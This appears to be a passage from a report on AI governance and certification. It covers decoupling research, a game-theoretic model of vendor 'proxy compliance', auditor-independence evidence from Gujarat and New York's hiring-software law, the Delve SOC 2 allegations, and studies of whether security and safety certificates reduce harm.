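Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt formal structures to satisfy outsiders and then let the actual work diverge from them. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. A company might set up an AI governance committee because customers ask about one, while the engineers who run the invoice agent change its limits without telling the committee. Meyer and Rowan also expected people to avoid looking too closely, because an inspection might reveal that the work doesn't match the structure. This includes outsiders such as accrediting agencies, which often accept credentials at face value.

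Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In *policy–practice decoupling*, people don't follow the rule. For example, a company might require two employees to approve each new supplier, but one has the other's password and approves everything alone. In *means–ends decoupling*, people follow the rule, but it doesn't achieve its purpose. Both employees might phone every new supplier as required, but if they use the number printed on a forged invoice, the call won't expose the fraud.

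An auditor could catch the shared password by watching how approvals happen. The forged phone number is harder to catch because two people did approve the supplier. Bromley and Powell think that gaps between means and ends have become the more common and more serious problem, as outside pressure pushes organisations to do what their policies promise. They also expect such organisations to become more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. After a fraud, for example, a finance team might add a third approver when it only needed to use a phone number from its own records.

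The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1999) that organisations increasingly formalise their work to make it auditable, often with harmful side effects. For example, a clerk who phones a supplier about an odd invoice may leave no record of the call. A company preparing for an audit might therefore replace the call with a required "supplier verified" field, which an AI agent can fill in by itself.

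### When judges accept a policy as proof

Companies can also influence what the law counts as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*. Companies respond to a vague law by inventing structures that show they take it seriously. The structures become normal, and judges start to treat them as a sign that a company obeyed the law.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this idea on a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had not discriminated because it had structures such as a grievance procedure. Judges did this most often when the employee had little power or when they had to rule on something nobody could observe directly.

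*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same data to see who won. It counted a judge as deferring to a structure only if the judge used it as evidence without seriously examining whether it worked, or despite knowing that it didn't. This happened in more than 35% of district court opinions by 1999, compared with between 20% and 30% in the 1970s and 1980s. The employee's odds of winning anything were about two thirds lower for each structure the judge deferred to. The drop was almost as large for each structure the judge had examined and found adequate.

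In one court case, an employer's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the person she accused. The policy also didn't protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still counted the policy in the employer's favour, because "any reasonable policy will do".

Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, and in cases where the law bars judges from drawing inferences against the employee. That makes it less likely that judges were generally deciding for the employer first and mentioning the policy afterwards as an excuse, though some of these employers may have had better cases.

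The evidence is old and comes from employment law, but a dispute over an AI agent could go the same way. A supplier who didn't get paid usually can't see how the company configured its agent, much as an employee can't see a manager's motives. Under the Texas law that mentions NIST's profile, a judge might have to decide what "substantial compliance" means, and would recognise a policy and a risk register much more easily than a good test. Colorado's new statute gives a judge more guidance because it spells out what human review requires.

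### A vendor, a buyer and a minimum requirement

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes the problem as a game between an AI vendor and the company that uses its product. If a company bought its invoice agent from an accounting software firm, the main terms of the model would mean roughly the following.

| Term | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
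| Auditability, t | How far others can check the product | Logs the buyer can export, permission to run tests |
| Mitigation, e | The vendor's work to prevent harm | A running total that stops split payments |
| Monitoring, m | The buyer's checks after the purchase | Staff who compare payments with invoices |
| Switching cost, s | How hard it is to change vendors | Approval rules and supplier records that work only in this product |
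| Floor | The least auditability that secures a sale | The buyer's supplier questionnaire |
| Independent audit, Δ | Checks that don't depend on the vendor's permission or the buyer's monitoring | A regulator's right to test the agent |

Before the game starts, laws and purchasing rules set the minimum auditability, the penalties, the switching cost and the amount of independent auditing. The vendor first chooses its auditability and mitigation. The buyer sees both, buys the product if its auditability meets the minimum, and then chooses how much to monitor. Harm then either happens or doesn't, and the regulator can penalise the vendor only with usable evidence.

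The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. The chance that the vendor's records and the buyer's monitoring produce usable evidence is

p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

Here exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, α measures how much usable evidence the vendor's auditability yields, and β does the same for the buyer's monitoring. If the sale goes ahead, the two sides receive these payoffs:

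Vendor: B − kₜt²/2 − kₑe²/2 − λF(θ − e)(p + Δ)

Buyer: V − I − kₘm²/2 − κ(θ − e)(1 − δp/(1 + s))

The vendor earns B from the sale, pays for auditability and mitigation, and expects a penalty that is scaled by λF and grows with both the chance of harm and the chance of evidence. Because the effort terms are squared, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, at rates set by the three k values. The buyer gets a product worth V, pays I to integrate it, pays for monitoring and bears harm of size κ. If there is evidence, the buyer can recover a share δ of its loss. Switching costs reduce that share because a vendor has less reason to compensate a customer who can't leave.

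The vendor therefore provides only the minimum auditability. Providing more would cost money and make a penalty more likely, without winning another sale. The buyer would respond by monitoring slightly less, but this would not fully offset the vendor's added risk of a penalty.

The vendor adds mitigation only until a little more would cost as much as it saves in expected penalties, and those penalties depend on evidence. *Lock-in*, or high switching costs, leads to harm because a locked-in buyer gains less from detecting the vendor's failures and so monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to face a penalty, so it does less to prevent harm.

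Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*. The vendor meets the visible requirement exactly but does less mitigation than would be best for society. This is similar to what people call compliance theater, except that nobody in the model is pretending, and the vendor supplies everything the buyer asked for.

### The model with numbers

In their worked example, θ is 0.6, so there is a 60% chance of harm if the vendor does nothing. The floor is 0.2, and the other constants in the equations below equal 1. The best outcome for society is to prevent all the harm, because even the last unit of mitigation costs only 0.6 and prevents harm that counts as 1. What the two sides actually do comes from solving two equations together:

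m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + m) + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6

With high lock-in, s is 9, so evidence is worth a tenth as much as it would be to a buyer who could leave freely. Without independent audits, Δ is 0. The solution is monitoring of about 0.03 and mitigation of about 0.23. To check the second figure, exp(−0.23) is about 0.795, dividing by 1.03 gives 0.77, and 1 − 0.77 is 0.23. The chance of harm is therefore 0.6 − 0.23 = 0.37.

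Burnat and Davidson give the first three rows of the table. The last two are not in their paper and come from solving their equations again with one number changed.

| Case | s | Floor | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Chance of harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 | Burnat and Davidson |
| Low lock-in, no audit | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Burnat and Davidson |
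| Low lock-in with audit rights | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | Burnat and Davidson |
| High lock-in, higher floor | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.19 | This report's own calculation |
| High lock-in, paperwork that yields no usable evidence (α near 0) | 9 | Any | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.51 | This report's own calculation |

Making it easier to switch cuts harm by about 27%, and adding audit rights removes the rest. Audits alone could eliminate the harm, because any Δ of at least 0.42 brings it to zero in this example, however locked in the buyer is. It's hard to say what 0.42 would mean in practice, since Δ is an index of the vendor's exposure to penalties, not a number of inspections.

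Raising the floor to 0.5 roughly halves the harm, even though the buyer is as locked in as before. By the same calculation, removing switching costs while keeping the old floor would leave harm at about 0.21, so in this example the higher floor reduces harm slightly more. It also costs the vendor more, so a sale would have to be worth at least 0.29 to the vendor, up from 0.12, and some vendors might decide not to sell.

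In the bottom row, the equations have no floor. The vendor would do the same small amount of mitigation whether the buyer asked for ten pages of documents or a thousand, because none of the pages could be used against it. The kind of evidence a framework requires therefore matters more than the framework's length. After a forged invoice gets through, an AI policy and a chart of responsibilities probably won't help anyone show what the vendor did wrong. A payment log that the buyer can match to its bank statement might help, as might the results of test invoices that the buyer was free to send.

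The model doesn't show which documents have a high α. A buyer could get a rough idea by checking which of the vendor's documents helped establish what happened in a few past incidents.

Burnat and Davidson apply a similar distinction to the EU's AI Act. Documents that stay under the provider's control mostly affect auditability, while the European AI Office's power to run its own evaluations counts as independent audit. In their model, mandatory incident reports and liability tied directly to harm both increase mitigation. A reporting duty helps only as far as incidents reach the regulator in a usable form. Liability for the harm itself would work even if the vendor controlled the evidence. The EU's revised product liability rules come fairly close to this, since they cover software and don't require proof of fault, but a claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

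### What the model leaves out

The floor, the most important number in the example, comes from outside the model. Vendors help write the requirements they later meet, as UiPath does with AIUC-1. A vendor with such influence would prefer a floor made of low-α documents, however many it required.

The buyer also behaves rather oddly, because it can see how much mitigation the vendor has done but decides whether to buy from auditability alone. That may be a fair description of a large company whose purchasing software checks only a supplier's status, but it doesn't fit a buyer who tests the agent with a batch of forged invoices before signing. A vendor that expected such buyers would have a reason to do more mitigation.

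The model also doesn't let the buyer install its own safeguards, such as a separate bank account for the agent. Monitoring benefits the buyer only by helping it recover money from the vendor. In practice, a finance team might spot a wrong payment in time for the bank to recall it. If so, lock-in could increase monitoring rather than reduce it, because a company that can't get rid of an unreliable agent has more reason to watch it closely.

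The game has one vendor and one round, so nobody can build or lose a reputation. Burnat and Davidson say that repeated dealings could discipline vendors or further entrench symbolic compliance. They also warn that audits can become ceremonial, in which case the audits would add little to Δ.

Nobody has fitted the numbers to data, so a harm of 0.37 is not an estimate for any product, and the gaps between the rows would change with other constants. Researchers can test the direction of the effects. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying companies that change providers, to see whether buyers monitor more once leaving becomes easier. They caution against simply comparing sectors, because a sector may have strict purchasing rules because its risks are high.

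### How a paper exercise can become real

A company may adopt a framework for show and end up following it. Meyer and Rowan are often cited for the idea that structures are ceremonial, but they allowed for something like this. They thought public displays of commitment could bind staff to make things work behind the scenes, and that the confidence this produced was "in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupled organisations, whose formal structures are separated from their daily work, were less effective overall.

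Even if the company seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only to win a contract, it still has to make somebody responsible for AI. That person might start a register and discover that an agent has been using the finance director's password, and their formal role would make it easier to raise the problem. Over time, the company would hire people who have never worked there without a register, and customers would begin to ask for what it promised. After a few years, dropping the controls might be harder than running them properly.

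A gap between policy and practice may also be an early stage of an honest effort to comply. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews. Companies under identical pressures let practice diverge from policy in different ways and for different reasons, and some gaps were unplanned. An outsider who finds an unenforced payment limit can't tell from the setting alone whether the company is faking compliance or is behind schedule.

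Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that an audit trail can distort a value but can also make it visible and practical. A company may sincerely want to pay small suppliers on time but do little about it until someone has to record how late each payment was.

Research on decoupling partly supports this optimism. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review by Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), describes how growing monitoring pushes organisations to carry out policies they first adopted for show. The policies can still fail. One study cited in the review found that the British police's adoption of part-time working led to only a marginal increase in part-time posts. At the invoice company, pressure from auditors might well stop the two approvers from sharing a password, but they might still call the number on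 the forged invoice.

The effect of a new role or committee probably depends a lot on its powers. According to Krieger and colleagues, many American employers set up equal opportunity offices with no real authority over discriminatory behaviour. Programmes that held the employer accountable for concrete targets did increase the number of women and minority managers. By analogy, an AI governance manager will probably achieve more with the authority to switch off the invoice agent and a duty to report how much money it has sent to the wrong people.

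## What happens when the audited firm chooses its auditor

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report usually chooses and pays its auditor. If one auditor is strict, the company can hire a more lenient one next time. Researchers can rarely measure how much this affects audits, because they would need to know what the auditor should have found. The best evidence comes from factories in India, where a research team could repeat the auditors' measurements.

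### A trial with polluting factories

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant three times, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards were strict even before the trial. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification.

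In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing who picks and pays the auditor would help. In a two-year experiment with the regulator, they randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
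| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who rechecks the readings | Hardly anyone | Staff of independent engineering colleges, who repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. The usual price was only 24,000, which means many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results.

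Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just under the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked odd. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties, reduced their pollution the most.

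In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them, so differences in quality between audit firms don't explain the result.

This is one of the few studies of auditing that follow a reform through to the harm it is supposed to reduce, and it used random assignment. It can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks alone would leave auditors with a reason to want to be known as lenient. The usual system already had the limit on consecutive years and the threat of losing certification, so those two safeguards weren't enough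 by themselves.

Rewarding auditors for accuracy would be easier for some checks on AI agents than for others. A pollution limit is a number, so a second engineer can check the first one's reading by measuring the same chimney a week later. A second tester could likewise send the invoice agent the same forged invoices, provided the company hasn't changed the model and the tester sends each invoice enough times to allow for chance variation in the results. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company's AI policy is adequate, so it would be much harder to reward accuracy on most of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001.

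Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. A customer can only refuse to buy an agent that gets a bad report, and may never see that report.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require companies to get an outside audit of an AI system. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

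The main result of a Local Law 144 audit is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool picks 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

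For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit report. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

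The published audits may also show better results than the missing ones would. An employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.6 has a reason to reconsider whether the law covers its tool, because if it doesn't, the employer need not publish the result.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints, which works poorly for this law because rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved. Even those who wanted to complain might not have got through, since the city's hotline misrouted three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls on the subject.

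Neither study checked whether the 18 audits were accurate, so both studies are much weaker evidence on audit quality than the Gujarat trial. But they suggest that independence rules achieve little when a company can decide it doesn't need an audit. In Gujarat, roughly 30% of the plants in the trial submitted no report in a given year, even though they could be closed for it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets stricter independence rules for auditors of the largest online platforms, which must pay for an outside audit every year. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't serve for more than ten years in a row. The platform still picks the auditor. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional audit firms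 may weaken the law's ambitious aims through standardised methods, subcontracting and tight timetables. Their paper is a legal and economic analysis, written before there were many such audits to examine.

### What two assessors say about their clients

Some schemes try to protect auditors by banning them from giving advice. The US Department of Defense does this in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which many of its contractors need. For *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments*, Heuchert and Hastings (2026) interviewed two of the scheme's lead assessors for about an hour each.

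Both said that clients ask for advice anyway. One, who had carried out more than 80 assessments against the underlying security rules, said this happened in at least half of the certification assessments. This assessor supported the ban because without it certification "becomes pay-to-play", but also thought that companies almost need a consultant for months to get ready. The ban therefore sends clients to a different firm for advice, which adds to the cost but prevents firms from assessing their own work.

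Two interviews can't show how common this is. Both assessors were experienced, came from the same online community and were describing their own conduct. An assessor who gave forbidden advice would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview about it. Heuchert and Hastings also didn't check whether the assessments were any good. The study is useful mostly for its description of the pressure, which accredited ISO certifiers probably feel too because they work under a similar ban on giving advice.

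### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up once valued at $300 million, sells software that it says gets companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. In March 2026, a former client using the name DeepDelver accused it of fabricating evidence and of writing the auditors' conclusions for them. The accusation rests on files from a Delve spreadsheet that anyone with the link could open until December 2025. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the files, many of them drafts.

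DeepDelver searched these reports for particular sentences and found the same one about security software in 493 of them. This is the best-known figure, but by itself it proves little, because companies that start from the same template will share a lot of text.

The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports, which cover a period of time, had the same tests and conclusions. In every one, the auditor couldn't test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company independently had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for the three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Every report also recorded no security incidents, in a sentence missing the same word.

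DeepDelver says some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems. These drafts would be embarrassing but not fraudulent if the auditors then did their own tests and rewrote the text before signing. But DeepDelver compared some drafts with the final versions clients published, and reports that the only change was a digital signature. Anyone with more of the final reports could repeat that comparison, and the auditors' working papers, if they exist, would show whether anyone did the tests.

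Delve denies the accusations. It says that it doesn't issue reports and that clients can use their own auditor or one from its network, according to The American Bazaar. It also says that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, according to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard templates. Templates could reasonably explain identical controls, and even identical tests, but not identical results for 259 companies.

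In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, blames an attacker who bought the product under false pretences and stole data. He calls the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". How someone obtained the files has little bearing on whether they are genuine, and Kaushik doesn't explain the matching test results. He apologises to customers and admits that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that interacts with audits. These steps are sensible for a company with a quality problem and don't amount to an admission of fraud.

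DeepDelver also has weaknesses as a witness. The author is anonymous and unhappy with the product. By the article's account, the author knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when those policies helped to answer a customer's questions. Still, much of the evidence is in documents that other people can check.

The start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve from its directory, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". The AICPA, which governs SOC 2, announced that it was "looking into" anonymous allegations about a vendor it didn't name. It said it would act against members who broke professional standards and refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. The notice was still on its website in June 2026, without a finding against anyone,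 and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

Companies that relied on bad reports may face consequences before anyone settles the facts. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, points out that these companies may be liable. For example, a company that copied a false claim about its security into an insurance application could have the same trouble as the insured company in the *Travelers* case.

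### How an honest audit can miss the problem

If the allegations are true, the remedy is to punish the people responsible and check auditors' work more closely. But a customer can also learn very little from a report by an honest auditor who followed every rule.

The scope may leave out what matters to the customer. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. Of the five, processing integrity is the most relevant to whether an invoice agent pays the right people, because it includes whether a system handles transactions accurately and with proper authorisation. A security-only report on the agent's platform could be flawless without covering that question.

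Auditors also have to rely on samples. Suppose the invoice agent makes 10,000 payments a year, 1% of them to the wrong account, and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance that all 25 are correct is 0.99^25, or about 78%. The auditor would have to check about 300 payments to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. Sample sizes aren't always based on this kind of calculation. Heuchert and Hastings cite a survey in the defence scheme which found that assessors often choose evidence based on their own judgment and sense of the risk.

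Kaushik is right that policy templates are normal in this business, and for a small company a good template is probably better than a policy it writes from scratch. Templates cause problems when the company doesn't change them to match what it does. DeepDelver's employer adopted policies that described security measures it didn't have, because nobody had a week to correct them. An honest auditor should catch some of these mismatches, but won't if they mainly check that the policy exists and that a manager has approved it.

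Finally, the customer may not read the report. DeepDelver says that quite a few large buyers never opened it and just ticked a box. Stricter buyers wanted proof, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. DeepDelver's employer had never had one done. In *The Delve Scandal*, the employment and privacy lawyer Lazzarotti advises readers of SOC 2 reports to check the scope, any suppliers left out of it, how old the test period is and whether the auditor is independent, all of which a buyer can check in under an hour.

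DeepDelver's employer negotiated Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for SOC 2, and the lower price also included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the audits had cost nothing, that would have left $30 an hour for the testers. As with the cheap audits in Gujarat, the fee was too low to pay for the work.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The AICPA's main remedy is *peer review*, in which one accounting firm inspects a sample of another's work. The AICPA had concerns long before the Delve affair. MNCPA's *PR Prompts* (2024), a newsletter from Minnesota's accounting society, refers to a December 2022 alert about risks that included auditors relying too much on SOC 2 software.

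In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers how to check for copied SOC 2 audits. If a firm's audits look risky, for example because it finishes them implausibly fast, the reviewer should pick several, often about five, and compare them. Audits with identical risk assessments, samples and tests count as "nonconforming", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). A reviewer who reads only one report can't spot copying. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two of them about 81% of the time.

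The weakness of peer review is its timing, because firms in the programme have one only every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and a busy firm can sign hundreds of reports in between. Firms that are unlicensed or never enrolled get no review. The AICPA planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews in June, and there are no published results yet.

The table sets out the main remedies and how far they apply to certificates for AI.

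| Remedy | Evidence | Use in AI certification |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, surprise rechecks and pay for accuracy, all together | A randomised trial found fewer false reports and less pollution | None |
| A limit on how many years an auditor can serve | Gujarat's usual system had one and still produced false reports | Not required for ISO/IEC 42001 |
| A ban on advice from the auditor | No trial; two assessors support it | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers have one |
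| Comparing an auditor's reports with one another | New in 2026, with no results yet | Could cover the SOC 2 part of a combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 report |
| Official searches for missing audits | The Comptroller's staff found far more potential violations than the city did | Only for New York's hiring law |

AI certification therefore uses some of the weaker remedies, but not the one that worked in a trial. Accreditation bodies watch some ISO audits in progress, which is a little like a recheck, but the auditor knows they are watching. AIUC comes closest to the trial's remedy in one respect, because vendors can't shop around for an easier tester, but AIUC also earns money when vendors pass. Even the six companies in the White House accord are hiring their own auditors.

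The Gujarat package would be expensive to copy in full, because the fee was nearly twice the usual price and someone has to run the fund and do the rechecks. It also needs an organisation with power over both auditors and the firms they audit. Burnat and Davidson's model, in which enough independent auditing removes the harm entirely, assumes that such an organisation exists.

Microsoft could choose its suppliers' assessors without a new law. It already decides which assessors it will accept and can stop a supplier's new orders. It could assign assessors at random to a few hundred AI suppliers, collect a flat fee from each supplier to pay for the work, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without notice. If it kept the current system for a similar group, it would find out within a year or two whether assessors report more problems when the supplier hasn't chosen them.

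## Whether certificates and controls reduce harm

No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework or a consultancy's framework to fewer incidents with AI agents. Most companies have run agents for only a year or two, and they rarely publish their losses. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) draws on 206 studies and standards and matches technical controls for agents to ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. A company could use the paper to find the control that goes with a clause, but not to learn whether companies with that control lose less money.

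Certificates for information security, workplace safety and pollution have a longer record. Insurers have compared insurance claims from companies with and without particular security controls, and researchers have tested several of the controls that agent frameworks recommend. This evidence is enough for an informed guess about which parts of a framework would protect the company with the invoice agent.

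### Security spending in hospitals

American hospitals have to protect patients' records and report large breaches, so researchers can compare hospitals' security purchases with the breaches they reported. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The result changed little when they adjusted the timing in the model to check whether breaches were leading hospitals to invest.

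Their explanation is close to decoupling. Some hospitals adopt a practice *substantively*, building it into daily work, while others adopt it *symbolically*, mainly to look respectable. Among symbolic adopters, security investment was associated with a chance of breach that rose year after year. Among substantive adopters, the chance rose for about a year and then stayed roughly flat. By 2013, the modeled chance of breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters.

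This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Angst and colleagues never observed whether hospitals used the security software they owned. A statistical model sorted the hospitals by how their breaches changed over time. The researchers called the group with the worse breach trend symbolic because its members tended to be small, older, for-profit hospitals in small chains, mostly as theory had predicted. A small hospital with two overworked IT staff would fit the same profile even if everyone there took security seriously. Security software also helps hospitals notice breaches they would otherwise have missed.

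Certification has had mixed results in hospitals. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) looked at hospitals that attested to the first stage of "meaningful use", a set of standards in a US programme to promote electronic health records. These hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term than similar hospitals, but didn't keep improving in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later, while malicious breaches by staff showed no link with attestation. The invoice company would likewise need separate evidence on forged invoices from outside, mistakes by the finance team and theft by employees, because the link with certification could differ for each.

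An earlier study by the same researchers, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), used data from 243 hospitals to compare breaches with how compliant the hospitals believed they were. Where security operations were mature, a breach damaged compliance, but compliance had no effect on security.

Hospitals that joined a health information exchange, a network for sharing patients' records, had a 35% lower risk of breach, according to a research summary from Temple University (2025). The summary attributes the lower risk to hospitals buying more security software after they joined. The benefit was larger where the exchange had strong governance and the state had security laws.

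Extra security spending was associated with more breaches in one study and fewer in another. One possible reason is that members of an exchange depend on one another. If a hospital shares records with 20 others, those partners would suffer from its carelessness and can complain about it, while a hospital that buys software to satisfy an inspector may hear nothing more until the next inspection. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

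### ISO 27001 and a narrower British scheme

ISO 27001 is the older standard most like ISO/IEC 42001, with a similar audit and list of optional controls. It has existed for two decades, so it is surprising that there is little good evidence on whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches.

Some of the research measures something other than harm reduction. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certificates and finds that share prices rose by more than market movements would explain. Investors could have been expecting new customers just as easily as fewer breaches. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, but it can't show whether certificates make breaches rarer because every organisation in the sample had one.

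*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) counts incidents before and after organisations adopted the paper's own security framework. Incidents fell by only 4% to 9% at four finance firms, which already had duties under ISO 27001 and similar rules. The paper explains that these firms were well protected to begin with. That may be right, but the counts are small. One firm went from 14 incidents to 13 and another from 24 to 23, and a firm that averages 24 could easily record 19 or 29 by chance. Incidents fell much more at two other organisations, from 35 to 18 and from 30 to 17. Chance probably doesn't explain those falls, but the paper compares each organisation only with its own past, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have helped.

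The figures for Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme are more striking, though the scheme covers only five areas of technical control, such as access rights and software updates. The basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that a certifier verifies, while the "Plus" version adds independent testing. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the government department responsible for the scheme, cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In a later figure from the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim.

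Those figures compare organisations that chose the certificate with ones that didn't, and the certified group was probably more careful already. Its members told the evaluators it was highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the certificate, though DSIT suspects some overconfidence in that answer. If the members are right, the controls could be very effective while the certificate adds little.

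The evaluation also included a survey of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials. About 22 of them (42%) said they met only some of the five technical controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the result is plausible because ISO 27001, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets a company leave out a control if it can justify the decision. A buyer who cares about a particular control, such as a daily payment limit, therefore has reason to ask about it even when the supplier has the broader certificate.

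### Injuries and pollution

The best evidence for management system certificates comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, the predecessor of ISO 45001, required companies to have safety procedures but didn't set a maximum number of injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for American workplaces. They estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cut cases in which a worker had to change or restrict their duties by 24%.

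They reached the 20% figure by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how each group changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. They did this to separate the certificate's effect from *selection*, meaning that safer workplaces are more likely to seek the certificate. A simple comparison would mix up the two.

In an invented example, certified factories go from an average of 80 injuries a year to 60, while similar uncertified factories go from 80 to 75. Without the certificate, the first group would probably have had about 75 injuries too, so the certificate prevented about 15, or 20%. If the average for all uncertified factories, including the badly run ones, is 100, then comparing 60 with 100 would suggest a 40% reduction, twice the real effect.

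Viswanathan and colleagues found that safer workplaces were more likely to get the certificate and that certification then made them safer still, which gives a buyer two reasons to value the certificate. But in a much smaller comparison of six Iranian companies, only one of the three with the certificate improved its safety record.

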